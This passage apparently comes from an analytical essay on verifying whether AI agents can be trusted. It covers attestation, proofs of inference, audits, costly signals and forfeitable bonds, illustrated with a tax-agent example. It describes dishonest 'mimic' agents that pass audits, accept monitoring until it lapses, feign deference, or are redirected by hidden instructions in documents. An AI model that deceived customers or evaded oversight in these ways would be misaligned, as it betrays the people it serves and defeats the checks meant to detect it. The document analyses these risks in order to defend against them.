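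The chip usually hashes the software that starts first. The weights load later, so a program inside the protected environment has to hash them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which this happens once at start-up, and later attestations tie each output to the model, the inputs and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). If a mimic's operator wrote the hashing program, the program could report the audited file's hash while a different file runs. Customers should therefore accept reports only from public hashing programs that someone they trust has read.

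Protected hardware can now run a large model with little loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models, the largest with 397 billion parameters, on the same machine with protection on and off. Protection reduced throughput by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with standard software. Much of the larger loss arose because each instruction to the GPU crossed an encrypted channel, which added about 12 microseconds. The well-configured software reduced this delay by sending many instructions together. Both researchers are at Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds or how long attestation takes at start-up.

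Researchers have broken hardware protections of this kind. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that one attack also let attackers forge attestation reports. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a different weakness, in which a customer verifies a genuine protected machine but her data goes to a compromised one.

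These failures matter more for mimicry than for ordinary cloud computing because the operator of a mimic may own the machine. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), trusted execution environments are designed to resist attackers who control the surrounding software, not attackers with physical access to the machine. A report from a data centre whose owner has nothing to gain from stolen bank records is therefore better evidence than the same report from a computer in the operator's office. The report normally identifies the software but not the machine's location, so the customer needs separate evidence of where the machine is.

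An operator can also spread the cost of an attack over many customers. In the running example, an agent that betrays its customer earns 2 more per job than a safe one. If breaking the hardware costs 10,000 in the same units, the attack pays for itself after 5,000 jobs, or sooner if several operators share it. Revoking the affected keys can end the attack, but only once the chip maker finds out about it.

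### Proving the computation itself

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights, and then attaches a proof to each reply showing that those weights produced it. To make the proof, the provider commits to the intermediate numbers in the calculation. The verifier tests random combinations of the equations that should connect them. If one number is wrong, almost every combination fails, so a fairly short check can cover billions of steps.

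Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve in November. One of its motivating examples is a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. Later that month, Solberg (2026) described a competing system in *Sable* and compared the two.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model reported | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
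| Speed | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | About 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default, in windows of 1,024 | The whole reply, including random choices |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much work as ordinary inference. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens (words or pieces of words), and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That price would be affordable for a tax return but not for every message between agents. Sable suits open-weight models because its proofs gradually reveal the weights.

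Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding errors vary from one machine to another. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. An auditor should therefore test the whole-number version, which is the one the proofs cover.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs for closed models running on ordinary software. Each proof would cover the provider's hidden system prompt as well as the weights, without revealing either. To save work, the method checks random samples of the computation. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the words in every reply and still pass. This tolerance is reasonable for catching a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, because the switch would change most of the computation. It offers little protection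 from a mimic, which could betray a customer by changing one account number on her tax return. Reducing the tolerance to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much work per proof and could still miss the changed account number.

Some checks, such as using protected hardware or rerunning the model, take far less work but require more information or stronger assumptions. A customer who has the weights, the full input and the random seed can repeat the calculation. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, lists a method that compares compact fingerprints of a model's activations. It can distinguish a model from a compressed copy almost perfectly from two output tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a protocol that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older proof system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds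 for a model with 7 billion parameters. The faster protocol replaces cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how well different models can be told apart.

Even a perfect proof of inference would not show what else the operator did with the customer's data. The operator of the dishonest tax agent could run the audited model, deliver a correct tax return with a valid proof, and sell the bank records from the input. Protected hardware has an advantage here because it can keep the operator from reading the input.

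### A verified model with an unverified disposition

Attestation can show which model ran, but the evidence about that model's disposition comes entirely from the audit. Let *u* be the fraction of mimics that pass the audit, and *f* the fraction of the others that get round the attestation, for example by forging a report. The fraction of mimics that can show a valid chain is then

*m* = *u* + (1 − *u*)*f*

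If attestation works perfectly, *f* is zero and *m* equals *u*. Better hardware therefore cannot reduce the share of mimics with a valid chain below the share the audit misses.

Suppose that half of all agents are safe and that 95% of safe agents can show a valid chain. The table uses invented rates for the audit and the attestation.

| Mimics that pass the audit | Other mimics that get round attestation | Mimics with a valid chain | Chance that an agent with a valid chain is safe |
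|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 20% | 28% | 77% |
| 50% | None | 50% | 66% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 61% |

With the weaker audit and leaky attestation, the customer is still just above the 60% she needs to hire anyone. But mimics now earn an average of 3, compared with 2.85 for safe agents, so mimics multiply. Perfect attestation would reverse this, although a third of the agents with a valid chain would still be mimics at the start.

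### Instructions, tools, memory and other agents

An honest model can be part of a dishonest agent, so attestation has to cover more than the weights. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose checks for agents that work across organisations. Each organisation gives its agents signed identity tokens, which can list the approved model and tools and include a hash of the approved system prompt. Every request carries a signed report of what the agent is currently running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token. The system also limits what an agent may do and keeps a signed record of its actions.

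They tested the design in a simulated group of organisations, with 14 kinds of attack on agents built from five language models. A panel of models judged whether each attack had been stopped. Turning on all the checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, and the agents did ordinary tasks about as well as before. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

The attestation checks had the clearest effect. They stopped every model swap, whereas without them every swap succeeded because the substitute performed the task and gave no sign of the change. With the checks, the system also stopped all tampered system prompts, up from 27%, and all tampered tools, up from 81%.

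The experiment simplified the full design by running everything in one process, which compared names and hashes directly instead of exchanging signed reports. Nguyen and Husain released software that handles such reports, but they did not use it to produce their results. In both versions, the machine that hosts the agent reports its own configuration without protected hardware to back up the report, so a dishonest host could lie.

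A more basic limit on detecting mimics is that each organisation approves its own agents. ATI can catch an outsider who tampers with an honest company's tax agent, but a dishonest company can approve instructions to copy bank records, and the agent will still match its token. To catch this, an outside auditor would need to read the instructions and sign their hash together with the hash of the weights. The operator could still keep the instructions secret from customers.

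Each remaining part of the agent needs a different kind of check:

- **Tools.** A hash can cover the code that calls an outside service, but not what the service does with the data. Song likewise excludes the truth of tool outputs from what the proofs would guarantee.
- **Memory.** ATI does not check it. Memory changes with every job, so comparing it with a fixed hash would not work. An operator could give each customer a fresh copy with an empty memory, and the attested software could enforce this.
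- **Other agents.** In the ATI simulation, the system checked only the first agent that a request reached. If that agent passes the bank records to a bookkeeping agent, the customer needs a separate chain for the bookkeeper.
- **Incoming text.** Hidden instructions in a document can redirect an agent whose configuration is exactly as approved. ATI stopped only 52% of such attacks, about the same as with no defence.

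Attested software can also reduce how much depends on the model's disposition. Suppose the tax agent runs inside protected hardware, and a short public program around it allows connections only to the customer and the tax authority. An auditor can read that program far more easily than the weights. The model might be willing to sell the records, but it would have no obvious way to send them to a buyer, and the operator could not read them either. This works best for narrow jobs. An agent that has to browse the web or hire other agents needs many more connections, and it could send the records out through any of them.

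### Trusting the attester

This may seem only to move the problem, since the customer now has to decide whether to trust the auditor. Mittal calls this objection "fatal-looking" and acknowledges a precedent for it. Attackers have compromised some companies that certify websites' identities, and browsers did not make the failures obvious.

Mittal's first reply is that attesters should publish work that others can repeat. An auditor would name a public test, give the random seed, and sign a complete transcript. Anyone could then run the test again and expose an invented result. The statements would go into a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed, so misconduct would leave a trace. ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering agents, includes a registry for validation results, but nobody had deployed that registry by May 2026.

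Attesters could also post a bond and forfeit it to a harmed customer if a repeated test showed that they had inflated a result. Customers could use several attesters and compare their predictions with how the agents performed. Customers who trust no attester could still test agents themselves, so a corrupt attester would make checking agents less convenient but not impossible.

Mittal concedes that these measures leave gaps. A provider and an attester who collude can profit until customers have seen enough outcomes to notice. Repeating a test exposes invented results but not a biased choice of tests. If a test is private, or its results vary too much to reproduce, customers again have to trust the attester's word.

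For safety audits, these exceptions may be the norm. Outsiders cannot repeat Gray Swan's tests, for example, because the test items are private. Outcomes are informative only if someone observes them. Suppose that an attester says 98% of the agents it certifies are safe when only 80% are, that every defecting agent betrays every customer, and that customers trace one betrayal in ten. Customers would then trace about 20 betrayals per 1,000 jobs, compared with about 2 if the attester were right. A registry that pooled their reports would soon detect the difference. A single customer with 100 jobs would still have a 13% chance of tracing none, and the woman with one tax return a year would learn almost nothing.

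Imamura offers a way to rely less on the auditor's honesty. A public audit program examines a secret file inside protected hardware, which signs the results together with the file's hash. The auditor then cannot misreport the results, and the customer never sees the file. Imamura suggests that this could work for model weights, but the demonstration ran a standard security scanner on Python code. The customer still has to trust the chip maker and judge whether the tests are any good.

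A developer could also run many audits and show customers only the favourable ones. Imamura recommends that customers specify which audits they require. An operator could still make small changes to a mimic and repeat the required audit until the mimic passes. A public log could expose such attempts if auditors recorded failures as well as passes.

### When certification is worth paying for

An agent with a good reputation may not need a certificate for every job. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) studied how the two work together in the market for Pokémon cards on eBay. Sellers can pay an independent company to grade a card, describe its condition themselves for free, or make no claim. The study covered 960,029 listings from 60,386 sellers. About 4% of listings had a paid grade and 33% had the seller's own description.

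Sellers paid for grading more often when a card was valuable, and less often when they had a strong reputation. Sellers with a good reputation also got higher prices for cards they graded themselves, but not for cards with a paid grade. Buyers apparently trusted a seller's own grade more when the seller had a reputation to lose.

Kido and Ohtsubo explain this with a signalling model. A good card is worth *V*, a bad one is worth nothing, and 30% of cards are good. A seller who makes no claim gets 0.3*V*. A seller who falsely claims that a bad card is good gets *V* if buyers believe it, which is a gain of 0.7*V*, but loses 0.5*R* in future business, where *R* is the seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. Buyers can fully believe free claims when lying would lose money, which is when *V* is below about 0.71*R*. Certification costs 0.2, and honest sellers prefer it when *V* is above about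 0.71*R* + 0.29. An honest seller with no reputation would therefore pay for certification when *V* is above about 0.29, and one with a perfect reputation only when *V* is above about 1.

When the researchers extended the model to repeated sales, sellers without a reputation could fail to build one because buyers doubted their claims, which left the sellers little reason to be honest. Certification could help these sellers by making their claims about good cards believable. This remains a prediction of the model, because the data cover different sellers at one time and do not follow sellers as their reputations change.

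Tax preparation resembles the part of this market where certificates are most useful, especially for a new agent, because a customer's bank records may be worth much more to a thief than the agent's reputation is worth to its operator. But cards are easier to certify than agents. In the model, a bad card can never get a certificate and buyers always discover a false claim, whereas a mimic may pass an audit and the theft of bank records may never be discovered. Certificates for agents therefore deserve less confidence than certificates for cards, even though customers need them more.

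### What each party can check

| Party | Can check | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A person hiring an agent | The names of the auditor and operator, and whether her software accepts the signatures | Her own software, the audit and the hardware |
| An agent hiring another agent | Signatures, hashes and nonces for every job, and sometimes a proof of inference | The audit, the hardware, and any tools or agents outside the chain |
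| The developer of the underlying model | Whether a file is its original release, and how that release behaves in its own tests | What other operators add to the model, unless the developer hosts the agent |

The agent is best placed to make routine checks, because it can do them in moments and repeat them without tiring. Someone still has to choose which auditors and chip makers it will accept. A developer can expose a fraudster who passes off an altered model as the original, but has no special knowledge of a model that an operator has openly modified. It can confirm that the file is not its own release, but the operator has already admitted that.

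Many openly modified agents will have no certificate. The lack of one is weak evidence against them, since an honest operator may be unable to afford an audit. Suppose 40% of safe agents and 10% of mimics have certificates. If half of all agents are safe, an agent without a certificate has a 40% chance of being safe, and the customer should not hire it. If 80% of all agents are safe, the chance is 73%, and she should. If few honest operators can afford a certificate, the rest may be shut out of a market where mimics are common but little affected where mimics are rare.

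Hardware attestation can still help an uncertified agent by showing that it has run the same weights, instructions and tools throughout its last 500 jobs, even if no auditor has examined them. Customers could then tie its ratings to that exact configuration, as Hu and colleagues propose. But a mimic that behaved well for all 500 jobs would have an equally consistent record.

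## Costly signals and forfeitable bonds

Another way to separate safe agents from mimics is to require a signal that would be too expensive for a mimic. The customer judges the agent by whether its operator chooses to bear the cost, so nobody has to inspect the agent's weights or test it without warning. A high cost alone, however, does not make a signal honest.

### Why the size of the cost is not what matters

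Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined workers who produce either 1 or 2 for an employer who cannot tell them apart. Schooling teaches them nothing useful, but an amount *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers skip schooling if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and more productive workers enrol if 2 − *y*\*/2 is greater than 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then tell the two groups apart by their schooling.

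If schooling cost productive and unproductive applicants the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it, however expensive schooling was. Everyone might still get the usual schooling, because the employer would assume that an applicant without it was unproductive. Spence also noted that a signal's cost can depend on one ability and not on another. If schooling is easier for quick learners, it can identify them, but it can identify honest people only if they also find it easier.

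Biologists took longer to distinguish the size of a signal's burden from differences in that burden between signalers. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a handicap, a waste of resources that a weak male could not sustain. Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that seemed to prove him right, and the idea became the standard explanation for honest signals. In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) argue that the model supports a different explanation, in which signals are honest because a larger display burdens a low-quality male more than a high-quality one, and males invest efficiently rather than wastefully.

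Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) later showed mathematically, in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, that honest signalling can be stable even when honest signallers lose nothing by it or benefit from it. This holds as long as cheaters would lose more than they gained.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested this on 196 students. Each sender had a hidden type, high or low quality, and chose one of two symbols to show a receiver. Both types wanted the receiver to give them a prize worth 1,200 forints, but the receiver earned money only by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing low-quality ones. The researchers varied how much more the second symbol cost than the first.

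| Extra cost of the second symbol | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for both types | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low-quality senders, 200 for high-quality ones | 71% | 58% |

Receivers did better than chance only in the last case. Honesty did not differ significantly whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the second symbol, got it free or received 100 for using it. Even with the right cost difference, receivers were wrong 42% of the time, partly because many high-quality senders never adopted the signal that would have helped them. People in a market may therefore need time to learn to use a signal that works in theory.

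### Burning money shows wealth

In the running example, a trusted safe agent earns 3 per job and a trusted defecting agent, the mimic, earns 5. Suppose customers trust only agents that first destroy an amount *k*, perhaps by running pointless computations. A safe agent then earns 3 − *k* and a mimic earns 5 − *k*, so the mimic earns 2 more whatever *k* is. If *k* is between 3 and 5, only the mimic can make a profit. A customer who sees an agent destroy 4 to win her business should therefore suspect that it plans to recover the money by defecting.

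Requiring every party to burn the same amount of resources can work when the honest party gains more from being believed. In many models of begging, a call of a given loudness reduces every chick's fitness equally, but food is worth more to a hungry chick than to a full one. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* describes a similar model, the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child signals its need and complete honesty is stable only if signaling reduces fitness by a relatively large amount. Trust reverses the incentives, because the party that intends to cheat gains the most from being believed.

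A signal can cost mimics more than it costs safe agents and still fail to deter them. Suppose being trusted is worth 3 to a safe agent and 5 to a mimic. If the signal costs the safe agent 2.5 and the mimic 4, both gain by sending it, the safe agent by 0.5 and the mimic by 1. To keep mimics out while remaining worthwhile for safe agents, the signal has to cost a safe agent less than 3 and a mimic more than 5.

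Spending on computation doesn't meet this condition, since an honest agent pays no less for electricity than a dishonest one. The spending shows that the operator has resources or expects to recover what it spends.

Effort is a better signal when good workers find it easier, but AI can remove that difference. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were widely used, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In the paper's simulation of a market with no written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

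Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between how well cover letters were tailored and callbacks fell by 52% after a platform introduced an AI tool for writing them. Employers relied more on work histories instead. Both studies concern human ability, not honesty, but the same problem applies to software agents from the start. Any agent can produce a long, careful proposal, so the apparent effort is weak evidence about who sent it.

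### Posting a bond

A bond is money or another asset that an agent forfeits if someone finds that it misbehaved. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time on these terms. A safe agent can expect to get most of its deposit back, which it couldn't if it had burned the computing time.

Suppose that each job requires a bond *S*. Let *d* be the probability that a defecting agent loses it after misconduct, and *f* the probability that a safe agent loses it after a false accusation. A safe agent earns 3 − *fS* on average, and a mimic that betrays every customer earns 5 − *dS*. The safe agent earns more when

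*S* > 2 / (*d* − *f*)

A larger bond can also leave the mimic with no profit at all, which happens when *S* reaches 5/*d*.

| Chance of losing the bond after misconduct | Chance after a false accusation | Bond at which both types earn the same | What each then earns | Bond at which mimics earn nothing | What a safe agent then earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 4.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5% | 40 | 1.0 | 50 | 0.5 |

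When customers detect and prove half of all betrayals, a bond not much larger than the mimic's earnings is enough to deter it. When they prove only one in ten, the bond must be nine times larger, and false accusations take two thirds of what a safe agent earns. If they prove only 8%, no bond works, because false accusations would bankrupt safe agents before the bond became large enough to deter mimics. In general, a bond can work only if an agent that misbehaves is at least five thirds as likely to lose it as an innocent one.

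Bonds also tie up money. A theft of bank records may take a year to discover, so the bond has to stay in place that long. At 5% a year, holding a bond of 40 costs 2, which is more than the safe agent in the second row earns. Releasing the money sooner would reduce this cost but also the chance of catching a thief in time. The stakes in the model by Gatta and colleagues had the same drawback.

### A working bond scheme

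In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a bond scheme that runs on Base, a public blockchain. A provider registers a promise that a program can check, such as never sending data to anyone outside a fixed list, and deposits a reserve. Software records each action the agent takes through its tools and sends the customer signed fingerprints of the record, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. A customer who suspects a breach files a claim and posts a small bond. The provider then has three days to hand the record to an independent verifier. If the record is missing, has been altered or shows a breach, the customer receives a fixed payout. Otherwise, the provider keeps the customer's bond.

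The researchers tested the checks on recorded runs from three sets of agent tasks. The checks detected 63.6% of runs that contained a violation and raised false alarms in 6.7% of the others. In the running example, those rates would require a bond of only about 3.5. When agents in two of the task sets had to log permissions and other relevant facts in a structured form, detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms to 7.4%.

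The results behind these averages varied widely between sets of tasks. The checks caught more than 90% of successful attacks in one set, but only 16% to 19% of violations in a set that simulated customer service, before the logging improved. Many customer-service rules depended on what the customer had agreed to in conversation, which the checks could not read. This limitation also caused false alarms. In one run, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, but the checks flagged the email because her address was not on the approved list.

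The detection rates hold only if someone files a claim. If customers ask for a check after only one job in ten, whether or not the agent misbehaved, *d* and *f* both fall tenfold and the required bond rises to about 35. The safe agent's average loss to false alarms stays the same, but its operator has to tie up ten times as much money.

The scheme assumes that the provider installs the recording software correctly and does not modify it, which is a more serious limitation for detecting mimics. It is designed for a provider whose agent might go wrong, and a fraudulent provider could route the stolen records around the software. Attestation could show that the software is running unmodified, but it would not detect copies of the records made elsewhere.

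An agent can also lose its bond without being a mimic. Customers may trick an agent into a violation to collect the payout, and Hua and colleagues think the provider should still pay, since agents ought to resist manipulation. This gives providers a good reason to make their agents robust, but it also means that a well-intentioned but gullible agent can lose its bond as often as a dishonest one. Willingness to post the bond therefore partly shows confidence in the agent's security.

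### Betrayals larger than the bond

The 2 in the formula is what a mimic gains from an ordinary betrayal. If one client's records were worth 200, the bond would have to exceed 444, even with the better detection rates in the table. A bond large enough to deter small thefts may therefore not deter a mimic that is waiting for a large one.

Serving many customers under a single bond creates the same problem. If an agent with a bond of 10 can gain 2 by betraying each of its 100 customers, betraying them all at once gains it 200 and loses it only 10. In an example from the blockchain scheme, a reserve covers ten payouts, and later claims have to wait until the provider adds money. A dishonest provider that knows how to trigger a violation could pose as its own customer and collect the payouts itself, emptying the reserve before real customers make their claims. The empty reserve would be publicly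 visible, so the provider could probably do this only once under the same name.

A bond paid to the victim also reduces her loss. With a bond of 10 and a 50% chance of winning a claim, the customer's average loss from betrayal falls from 6 to 1. She can then reasonably hire an agent that has only a 20% chance of being safe, instead of the usual 60%. Such a bond would protect her substantially better than ordinary business terms do. The terms OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025, for example, cap the company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

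But money cannot make leaked medical records private again or bring back someone who has died. Compensating the customer also doesn't help when an agent harms somebody else. Only a party registered for the session can claim under the blockchain scheme, and a company whose agent cheats outsiders on its behalf has no reason to report it.

An insurer could provide more money than a small operator has. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard that combines risk assessment, underwriting and compensation for users of AI agents. Insurance protects the customer even if the operator disappears, but it can weaken deterrence. An operator that pays a fixed premium loses nothing more when its agent betrays someone, unless the insurer makes it bear part of the loss. The insurer could charge suspicious operators more, but it would first have to identify them.

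### Other sacrifices, and whether a patient mimic could make them

Little work appears to apply costly signalling directly to AI agents. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies signalling theory to the organisations that build AI. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that an AI system can dilute its costly signals with cheap talk, such as a semblance of competence. The closest proposal, a short and openly speculative passage in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), concerns an AI's willingness to accept human input.

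The reasoning follows Spence. If a human can replace an AI's choice with their own, a misaligned AI loses more than an aligned one, because its preferred choice is further from the human's. Asking for input could therefore be a sign of alignment. But a misaligned AI could ask only when little was at stake, so counting how often an AI asks would not be enough. For example, a dishonest tax agent might consult its customer about every deduction and never mention where it sends her records. The paper suggests that a better design would consider which decisions the AI asks about, but it does not work one out.

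Accepting outside monitoring has similar strengths and weaknesses. If a monitor would stop any betrayal, a mimic that accepts monitoring earns 3 per job, the same as a safe agent. As long as plenty of customers don't require monitoring, the mimic can earn 5 from them instead, so agents that volunteer for monitoring are more likely to be safe. Once most customers insist on it, a patient mimic can accept monitoring too and wait for it to lapse. The mimic can wait for years because it earns as much as a safe agent in the meantime. Monitoring still protects customers during that time, but they can no longer learn much from an agent's acceptance of it.

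An agent could instead give up the means of betrayal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that becomes more trustworthy by credibly committing to erase private information. A mimic loses more from this than a safe agent does, because a safe tax agent has no use for old bank records and a mimic does. A patient mimic could not profit later from erased records. Proving that nobody kept a copy is difficult and requires something like protected hardware that held the records throughout. The paper also warns that irreversible commitments can prevent recourse when the stakes are high and make extortion easier.

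Giving up copies of the agent is a less promising signal. An operator might commit to running only ten copies, which would limit how many customers the agent could betray at once. But an operator can run more copies under other names, and deleting one set of weights does not show that no other exists. If the operator of a safe agent keeps the commitment, it also restricts the agent's spread, which trust was supposed to help.

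Refusing profitable but harmful work does not reliably distinguish a safe agent from a mimic, because it costs both the same amount of money and the mimic has more to gain from the trust that follows. Suppose a mimic expects to earn 5 a month from trusting customers without ever being caught, and values each month's income at 95% of the previous month's. Its future income is then worth 100, so it should refuse any bribe below 100 if accepting would expose it. Refusing a bribe of 150 would be informative, but the same calculation values a safe agent's future earnings at only 60, so few operators could afford many such refusals. An operator can also stage a refusal at almost no cost by having an accomplice offer a huge bribe and publicly turning it down.

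Spence counted time among the costs of a signal, but a long waiting period delays both types equally, so it deters mimics only if they have to wait more often. Suppose an agent does one job a month, customers trace one betrayal in ten, and a mimic must sit out a waiting period under a new name whenever they catch it. The mimic then earns 5 a month for an average of ten months before each wait. A seven-month waiting period lowers its long-run average to 2.9 a month, just below the safe agent's 3.

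A mimic with several identities can avoid most of this burden. Its operator can register a hundred names on the same day, let them all age together, and switch to the next whenever customers expose one. Waiting holds back a person, who can do it only once at a time, but software can wait under many names at once. For the wait to be evidence of trustworthiness, a customer has to require a separate bond or fee for each name throughout it.

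### What separation costs a safe agent

A signal can perfectly separate safe agents from mimics and still give safe agents little reason to use it. In the running example, a signal has to cost mimics 5 to keep them out. If it costs a safe agent half as much, as schooling did for Spence's more productive workers, the safe agent spends 2.5 of the 3 it gains from being trusted and keeps 0.5 per job. An operator that could earn 1 from work requiring no trust would do that work instead.

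Spence found that signalling can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers in his example are productive and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone 1.5. With schooling as a signal, the less productive workers earn 1 and the more productive ones keep less than 1.5 after paying for school. Safe agents may face a similar loss when they are common. If 70% of agents are safe, customers will trust every agent without a signal, and a safe agent earns 3 instead of the 0.5 it earns when it signals. But this trust lasts only until mimics multiply, so safe agents may need the expensive signal to stay in business.

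Better imitation tools force safe agents to spend more on signals. If a signal costs mimics five times as much as it costs safe agents, a safe agent can keep mimics out by spending 1. If a new tool cuts that ratio to two, the safe agent has to spend 2.5. Vaccari (2026) modelled this in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* for people who use AI to demonstrate ability, for example in job applications. Easier imitation forces able people to produce more to stand out, and the extra work can outweigh what AI saves them, even though employers still identify them correctly. AI providers can profit from making imitation easier, because able people then buy more assistance.

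Safe agents could pass some of the cost on to customers, who gain 4 from each honest job. But a higher fee also attracts mimics. If the fee rises by 2, a trusted mimic earns 7, so the signal has to cost a mimic 7 to deter it. A safe agent that pays half as much for the signal then spends 3.5 and keeps 1.5, so half of the fee increase goes on signalling.

Bonds can waste much less than a costly signal. When customers prove half of all betrayals and safe agents lose 5% of their bonds, a bond large enough to leave mimics with no profit costs a safe agent 0.5 per job, plus the cost of tying up the money. If the fee rises, keeping mimics out uses up only a tenth of the increase. When customers prove only one betrayal in ten, the safe agent keeps 0.5 per job, the same amount it kept after paying for the wasteful signal.
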